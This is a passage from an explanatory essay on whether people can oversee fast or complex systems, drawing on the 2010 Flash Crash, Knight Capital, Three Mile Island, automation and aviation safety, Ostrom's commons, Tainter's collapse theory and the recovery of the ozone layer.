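The equation is also too optimistic in assuming that corrections can be as large as needed. Suppose infections grow by 10 per cent a day and a team of contact tracers can prevent at most 500 new infections a day. The team can hold the outbreak at 5,000 infected people, but above that number it falls further behind every day, even with perfect information.

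### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are the usual example of Wiener's warning that machines can act before their overseers understand what is happening. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by more points within a single day than it ever had before.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares, traced the crash to a single large sale. At 2.32 p.m., a fund began to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. They were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the passages quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the fund used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

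High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and completed the sale in about 20 minutes. The fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using programs that took account of price and time.

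The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By 2.45 p.m., outstanding offers to buy it had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's computer then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover almost at once and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. But many shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

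The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the regulators' explanation. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a finance blog, CME says that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of volume while the fund was selling, and that traders were plainly pessimistic well before the sale. CME had a reputation to protect, but such a small share of volume does leave room for other causes. However, volume is a poor measure of a sale's effect when fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

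Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. In normal conditions, these traders buy up the last few contracts at a given price just before the price moves, which costs slower traders a little money each time. When everyone wants to sell, the same behaviour pushes prices down further.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, the American broker Knight Capital failed to stop a fast trading system, though it had plenty of time. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012, it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, and nobody had checked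 whether the program would still stop when it should.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that from about 8.01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as warnings, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server began to fill the same orders repeatedly. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million.

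Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits, its figures lagged when trading was heavy, and it couldn't stop orders. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too.

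Knight's staff therefore had almost an hour and a half before the market opened and 45 minutes afterwards, a long time even by human standards. They were slow because they had to work out what was wrong before deciding what to do. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, and it fined the firm $12 million. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed most of the delay. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have worked without anyone intervening.

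### Faster than a person can react

Some market events are too quick for anyone to interrupt. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues made the best-known case for this in a 2013 paper, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), searched the prices of many American stocks from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. It found frequent crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950. It argues that below these durations the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

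Prices can also jump in a fraction of a second when few people are offering to trade and one large order uses up all the offers, so the speed of these events doesn't prove that competition between machines caused them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found that liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, played the dominant role in such events. That weakens the case for a distinct all-machine phase, though Henrichs and colleagues agree that automated trading makes it extremely difficult for people to intervene.

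Computers also have to work with late information. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots the delay between a trade on one exchange and its report to the whole market. Sometimes several consecutive trades are reported at the same instant. A program that acts within milliseconds can therefore be using outdated information, as Brehmer's fire chiefs were when their crews' reports came late.

### Trading halts

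Nobody can supervise a half-second market crash as it happens, so people have to set rules in advance to control it. The most common rule is a trading halt. Like a lockdown, it temporarily stops the problem from growing, which gives a slow overseer time to catch up.

The pause in the Flash Crash began when the next trades would have set off a chain of automatic sales. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange's computer executed none of them, according to the finance education body IFM. Other halts depend on how far prices have moved. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, lists limits at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent for some American futures contracts and traces such limits to the crash of October 1987. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reports that, after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed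 halting any single stock that moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

CME Group (2010) says its five-second pause ended the Flash Crash by giving traders a chance to place new orders. The E-mini rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4 per cent, in the three minutes after trading resumed. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the fall was already extreme when the pause began, and buyers might have returned anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an orderly reopening, but they did not test what would have happened without a pause.

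Halting only part of a market may do harm. On the day of the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this worsened the crash. Sellers facing a delay in New York could send their orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers.

The market-wide halts of March 2020 are a larger test. American share trading stopped four times that month as the pandemic spread, and the SEC asked the exchanges to study what had happened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) came from the exchanges, the brokers' own regulatory body and industry advisers, so the exchanges were judging halts they run themselves. The group also had no similar market without halts for comparison.

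A trading halt can speed up a fall if traders see it coming and rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

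## Can a system be too complex for its operators to understand?

Knight Capital's staff had plenty of time to stop their trading system, but they did not understand what it was doing. Anyone who runs a large system can have time to act but no idea which action would help. If some systems are always this hard to understand, responding faster won't bring them under control.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many different responses an operator needs. Suppose the operator of a chemical plant has ten buttons and may face any of 1,000 faults, and that no button gives the same result for two different faults. Each button can then produce a given result, such as a tank temperature of 80°C, for only one fault, so the ten buttons can produce it for at most ten faults. The 1,000 faults must therefore lead to at least 100 different results, however cleverly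 the operator chooses. Holding the tank at 80°C every time would take 1,000 buttons.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*variety of outcomes* ≥ *variety of disturbances* − *variety of responses*

The plant has 1,000 possible faults and 10 buttons, which leaves at least 100 possible outcomes. In base-10 logarithms, the variety of the faults is 3 and the variety of the buttons is 1, so the variety of the outcomes is at least 2.

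The law is this strict only when every disturbance needs its own response. One of Ashby's exercises describes a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One drinks only sherry or wine, another only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only the gin and the sherry to please whichever guest comes, because sherry suits two of them. Similarly, if each of the plant's buttons gave the same result for up to 20 faults, the minimum would fall from 100 outcomes to five. A system can also absorb disturbances without responding, as a well-insulated tank does in cold weather. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering.

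Dewhurst (1991) objects in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the law is "a limited tautology", and that treating it as a fact about the world may lead designers to miss other ways of controlling a system. Ashby had conceded the first point, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a theorem about how someone can arrange entries in a table. The law therefore can't show that any particular system is too complex for its operators. Showing that requires counting the disturbances that need different responses, and there may be far fewer of them than there appear to be.

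Ashby thought that large systems are hard to control mainly because their disturbances tend to be more varied, and that people blame size itself too readily. These disturbances are often related, which leaves fewer combinations to handle. Ten warning lights that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, but if they always come on together, when one pump fails, the operator has to deal with only two patterns, all off and all on. Ashby argued that an operator who cannot add responses can reach the original standard of control only by discovering such relationships. Otherwise, the operator has to leave some problems alone.

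### Does good control require a model?

An operator might know which response to use for each fault without understanding the fault or the response. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appeared to rule this out.

Their theorem is easier to follow with an example. A lock-keeper sees whether a river is low, normal or high and then sets the gates of a canal. The river and the gates together determine the water level in the canal. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

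*entropy* = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the three river levels are equally likely, and the keeper always gets the canal right when the river is low or normal. When the river is high, he tosses a coin between a setting that works and one that floods the towpath. The canal is then right five times in six, and the entropy is 0.65. If he always used the setting that works, the entropy would be zero.

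The proof generalises this. If a regulator takes different actions in the same situation, with different results, it can make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose result is already more common. The best regulators therefore produce a single result in each situation. If two actions give the same result, choosing between them at random does no harm but adds needless complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same situation.

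The theorem proves no more than this, so a keeper with a card that lists three river levels and three gate settings satisfies it even if he doesn't know why the settings work. A keeper who never touches the gates also satisfies it if the canal stays level anyway. In a comment on *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a reader quotes the researcher John Wentworth calling the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen in mathematics.

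Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. Their definition of success is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F would meet it. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, but real operators rarely do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the theorem's premises, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have found the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose.

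In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a replacement for the original good regulator theorem. Whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as information arrives. The beliefs may be trivial, though, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the system.

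Neither theorem shows that an operator must understand a system to control it. The lock-keeper's card works until something happens that isn't on it, such as a barge sinking across the gates. He then has to work out what to do from what he knows about the canal.

### Systems made of nearly independent parts

How much an operator has to know depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect each other. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that most complex systems consist of nearly independent parts. Each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there in the short run, and depends only on their total or average behavior in the long run.

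Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature in a few hours, but the differences between rooms take days to disappear. After a few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to measure temperatures throughout the building.

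Near-independence also makes faults much easier to find. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. An engineer who can test each part of a machine by itself has the same advantage.

Simon thought systems made of stable units were common because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers making watches of 1,000 parts, with a 1 per cent chance that a telephone call interrupts them as they add each part. One loses the whole unfinished watch at every call. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that the first would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

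Simon was writing about how people understand complex systems, but managers rely on the same property. The head of a hospital can plan next year's budget from the number of patients on each ward without knowing their names. However, Simon warned that if important systems exist without this structure, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out how they behave would take more memory and calculation than people can manage.

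### Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some industrial systems are dangerous because their parts are not independent enough. He identified two properties that make major accidents likely, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A summary from the American health agency AHRQ, also titled *Normal Accidents*, describes an interactively complex system as one in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. In a tightly coupled system, a process must finish within a certain time once it starts, so nobody can pause it to think. Nuclear power stations have both properties, while Perrow thought universities were complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent lecturer.

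His main case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to cool one of its reactors stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on those pumps closed after maintenance, and a paper tag hid one of the warning lights. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought the valve had closed.

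More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Cooling water was escaping through the open valve, but the gauge the operators relied on showed a rising water level. They had learned never to let that level get too high, so they cut back the emergency water supply. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half the reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped.

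Each fault was small, and the operators responded sensibly to what the panel showed them. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019)). He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system works. He did not mean that they are frequent (Psych Safety, *Normal Accidents*). He also saw no easy fix, because adding slack and spare capacity would make these systems safer but less efficient.

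In 2001 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, the strongest example for Perrow's theory. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer then recommended new instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them out before the Three Mile Island accident. The combination of faults surprised the operators at Three Mile Island, but someone in the industry had already understood the most important part of it.

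Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it gives no accident rate. If complexity and tight coupling make accidents inevitable but not frequent, 30 safe years at a plant cannot refute the theory. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* makes the related objection that complexity and tight coupling cannot cause an accident without some event to set it off.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Perrow believed that no organisation could safely run systems that combine unpredictable interactions with tight coupling, because the two have conflicting requirements. According to *Book Review*, a review of his book, operators need to act promptly on their own judgement when interactions are unpredictable, but tight coupling requires central control because one operator's action quickly affects everyone else.

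In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to meet both demands, which they called high-reliability organisations. They observed American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, officers normally give orders down a strict hierarchy. But when aircraft are landing every minute or so, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. In air traffic control, colleagues gather behind a controller whose screen is unusually busy and watch for anything the controller might miss.

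These organisations also reward people for admitting mistakes. When a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in, officers redirected all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, they commended him at a ceremony.

The research shows that one organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others, which Perrow's argument seemed to exclude. It is much weaker evidence about what causes safety, because the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Aircraft carriers and control centres also practise constantly and spend a great deal on spare equipment and people, which a company under pressure to cut costs may not do.

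In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against records of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. The record seemed to count against Perrow, because no American weapon had exploded by accident and no false alarm had started a war. But Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

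Sagan also found that a safety measure can create a new danger. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring an early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken radio link. If the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, the accident would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, partly because military units had reasons to hide their mistakes or describe them as successes, which kept others from learning from them. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations work well and had never claimed that good organisation prevents every accident. The near misses don't settle the disagreement, since in each one the system failed and someone caught the failure. But the officer with the headlights was improvising,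 which may not work every time.

### Ironies of automation

Designers can try to prevent operators' mistakes by automating the operators' work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this often makes the remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave people to deal with whatever the designers could not foresee. The operator then spends most of the time watching a machine that seldom fails. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

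When an automatic system fails, the operator has to take over with skills that have gone unused. The first people to supervise the system can usually manage because they used to do the job by hand, but their successors never did. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Air France flight 447 fits her description closely. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

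In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or working out which instrument had failed. Practice at the controls alone might therefore not maintain these thinking skills.

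Evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. It also left out examinations in which the AI was helping, so it can't show whether patients were worse off overall.

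### Why flying became safer

Air travel shows that complexity and automation do not always make systems less safe. Many airliners of the late 1960s carried a flight engineer to watch the engines and other equipment, a job that computers now do under the supervision of two pilots. In *Airline Safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) found that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

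Perrow could reply that an aircraft with more parts may still have fewer surprising interactions. A device that warns pilots of a mountain ahead, for example, adds equipment but makes their job simpler. This is a fair point, but researchers would have to measure interactive complexity before looking at the accident record. Otherwise they could call any system simple once it turned out to be safe. Better engines and weather forecasts also explain part of the improvement in safety, so the record is imperfect evidence of how well pilots understand their aircraft. It does show that a system can become much more automated and much safer at the same time.

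Airlines had several advantages that other industries lack. Controllers keep aircraft apart, and a failure on one seldom affects the rest. Designers leave a large safety margin, so an airliner with two engines can fly on one. The results of a crash are immediate and public, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. Airlines make more than 30 million flights in a normal year, so even a rare fault will probably appear often enough for someone to recognise it.

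Airlines also learn from mistakes that don't cause accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes, usually without a penalty. Regulators require pilots to practise emergencies regularly in simulators, which partly answers Bainbridge's worry about unused skills. New designs take years to approve, so people have time to learn about an aircraft before another replaces it.

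The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much these conditions matter. Boeing added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor showed it pointing too high, and did not mention the software in the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a faulty reading led to a crash in Indonesia. Regulators kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and in March 2019 the same software caused a second crash in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The aircraft flew independently, but they all carried the same software, and regulators around the world then had to ground every one.

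## Do culture and institutions make up for individual limits?

No pilot flies enough to learn from experience about a fault that appears once in ten million flights, but an industry that pools its records can detect it. If groups can generally learn things that their members cannot learn alone, the errors people make in laboratory experiments may matter much less for whole societies. But the organisations that do this need staff, training and taxes, and their cost may rise faster than their benefit.

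### Knowledge that nobody worked out

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but people who only boil manioc can still poison themselves over many years. A cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and see no harm, like the factory manager who cut maintenance. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa about 400 years ago without this method, and cyanide poisoning from manioc is still a problem in parts of the continent.

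Henrich, like Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson before him, attributes such methods to cumulative culture. People copy those who seem healthy or successful, including habits whose purpose nobody understands. Over generations the useful habits spread and people add to them, even if nobody connects the illness with its cause.

Copying also loses skill, because most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a model from 2004, Henrich assumed that everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. The average skill then changes each generation by

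*change in skill* = −*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* is how much copies vary. In a larger group, somebody is more likely to surpass the teacher by luck or talent, and the next generation can copy that person. If *α* is seven times *β*, skill improves only in groups of more than about 600.

Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania stopped making bone tools and catching fish after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Some archaeologists reply that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop. Studies of hunter-gatherers have also often found no link between population and the complexity of tools.

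Even if Henrich is right, this kind of learning needs many generations and many separate groups, so that people can copy the groups that do well, as when a village adopts its neighbour's way of preparing manioc. People can't learn to manage the atmosphere this way, because they all share one and have no other planet's example to copy.

Groups also know more than any one member because the members know different things. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without needing to know why it is scarce. But prices reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay, so a factory that can pollute a river for free has no financial reason to stop.

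### Rules for sharing a pasture

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals for generations, often with no private owner or government official in charge. The long-lived institutions she described in *Governing the Commons* (1990) were all more than 100 years old, and the oldest was more than 1,000.

In 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Damage from overgrazing can take years to appear, but neighbours could check whether a family was following the rule by counting its cows on the day they went up the mountain.

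Ostrom identified eight features that such institutions tended to share. They had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules. The people who monitored the resource were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes without much trouble or expense. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and large systems were made up of smaller ones that mostly ran themselves.

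Ostrom also studied communities that had failed, including some Turkish fisheries, and found that none of the clear failures had more than three of these features. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. The rules may not have caused the success, though, because people who already trust each other may find it easier both to agree on rules and to show restraint. Ostrom's cases were also small, each with between 50 and 15,000 users in a single country. The binding votes that saved the pool in Hauser's experiments involved groups of only five people.

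An institution can carry out a plan that takes longer than any career and still produce something that is no longer needed. In the 1830s, Sweden began planting oaks on the island of Visingsö to provide timber for warships. Foresters tended them for about 140 years, but by the time the oaks were ready, navies had long since stopped building wooden ships.

### When each solution costs more than the last

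Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, laws and garrisons, all of which need upkeep. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) argues that adding more eventually stops being worthwhile. People tend to try the cheapest and most productive solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same cost. Suppose a kingdom's first canal waters 1,000 fields, its second 500 and its third 50, and maintaining each canal uses up the harvest of 100 fields. The third canal increases the total harvest but leaves the kingdom poorer. A state that keeps adding such canals has nothing in reserve for a crisis, and its taxpayers have less and less reason to support it. It may then collapse, which Tainter defines as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity."

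His main example is the Western Roman Empire. Early conquests paid for themselves, and treasure from Macedonia allowed Rome to stop taxing its own citizens in 167 BC. When expansion ended, Rome had to pay for the defense of long frontiers out of what its farmers could produce each year. The army grew from about 300,000 men before AD 235 to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. The emperor Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, may also have doubled the bureaucracy.

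These changes kept the empire going for a time, but farmers had to pay for them. Diocletian's land tax was due whether or not anyone farmed the land, and by the reign of Valens (364–378) people had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land in some provinces. Tainter thinks high taxes explain this better than exhausted soil, because Egypt lost as much farmland as other regions even though the Nile renewed its soil every year.

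The eastern half of the empire is a problem for this argument, because it had the same reforms and similarly heavy taxes but lasted until 1453. The historian Peter Heather argues that much of the Roman countryside was prosperous in the fourth century, and that outsiders brought down the West. The Vandals, for example, captured Carthage in 439 and deprived the government of some of its richest tax revenue. Some historians also read the Roman laws about deserted land as evidence of disputes over who owed the tax, which would make the laws a poor guide to how many fields lay empty. *Growth and Decline* (Roman and Palmer, 2019) points out that scholars also disagree about when the word "collapse" applies.

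In later work, Tainter argued that the eastern empire survived the seventh century by becoming simpler. After losing its wealthiest provinces, it cut its administration and gave soldiers land in place of most of their pay. If he is right, a society can sometimes choose to cut its costs before it collapses. Like Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap, Tainter's theory is hard to test because nobody can directly measure what a society gains from an extra layer of officials.

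### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Researchers can measure returns more directly in science and technology. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything, a problem he called the burden of knowledge. He found that the age at which American inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and that they were working in larger teams and narrower fields. Longer training leaves less of a career for new work, so longer lives might help here.

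Knowledge can also get easier to learn. Schools now teach mathematics that only a few scholars once understood, and a new theory can make much of the old one unnecessary. Jones and Bruce Weinberg later found that physicists did Nobel-winning work unusually young in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics was replacing older ideas.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results using a simple equation:

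*growth rate* = *research productivity* × *number of researchers*

The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping this up in the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the American economy, research productivity, or each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, had halved about every 13 years.

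This partly reflects how productivity is measured. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, so a researcher today may add far more transistors than one in 1971 and still appear less productive. The figures for the whole economy also leave out some benefits of research, such as longer lives. Chips kept improving at the same rate because companies hired more researchers. Falling productivity made progress more expensive, but it would slow progress only if societies could no longer increase research effort fast enough.

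### Delay in The Limits to Growth

Tainter explains collapse mainly by the resources that complexity requires, whereas *The Limits to Growth* (1972) treats delay as a central cause. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, business leaders and officials. They used World3, a more detailed version of Forrester's world model.

In the simulated world, population and industry grow beyond what the planet can support because pollution takes years to do its damage, families take decades to adjust to lower death rates, and factories last a long time. If people felt the effects of a limit at once and responded, growth would slow as they approached it and then level off. While population and industry exceed what the planet can support, they also use up soil and resources, so it can support even fewer people and the overshoot becomes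 a collapse.

The book illustrated the delay with the pesticide DDT. In one simulation, farmers started using less of it in 1970, but the amount in fish kept rising for about 11 years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. In World3, a package of limits on births and industrial growth stabilised the simulated world if it began in 1975, but not if it began in 2000.

Researchers at the University of Sussex replied in 1973 that modest, steady improvements in technology would postpone the collapse indefinitely. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how fast technology improves, which the model can't predict.

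Comparisons with data up to about 2020 can confirm the growth in the book's scenarios but not what follows it, because the scenarios barely differ before then. In 2008, Graham Turner found that the world from 1970 to 2000 had closely followed the book's standard scenario, which ends in collapse. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found that two other scenarios fit best. One assumes larger resources and still ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and leads to a milder decline.

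### The ozone layer

The recovery of the ozone layer shows that institutions can succeed even when both the harm and the repair take decades. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but many other uses continued.

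In 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

| Year | Event | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning | 0 |
| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | 11 |
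| 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| About 2000 | Ozone-depleting chemicals peak above Antarctica | 26 |
| About 2066 | Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level | 92 |

The last date is a forecast from a 2022 scientific assessment. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, reports that the assessment also projects recovery by 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow mainly because the chemicals already in the air take so long to break down. CFC-12, one of the most common, lasts about 100 years on average, so about 60 per cent of it would remain 50 years after all emissions stopped. Rowland died in 2012 and Molina in 2020, long before the ozone layer they had warned about is expected to recover.

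*Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence* (Battaglia, Mei and Dumas, 2018) argues that institutions must always lag behind technology because they gain confidence in a rule only after long observation of what it governs. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem. Governments adopted it before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, and at first agreed only to halve CFC production and use over about a decade. As the evidence improved, they strengthened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, requiring rich countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996.

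Progress is hard to see from year to year. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, which the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. It could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had not fallen since 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which puts recovery in the 2070s.

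The treaty also needs constant monitoring, as Ostrom's pastures did. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Another leak is legal because the treaty exempted chemicals that factories turn into other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Reported use for this purpose rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

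### Why carbon dioxide is harder

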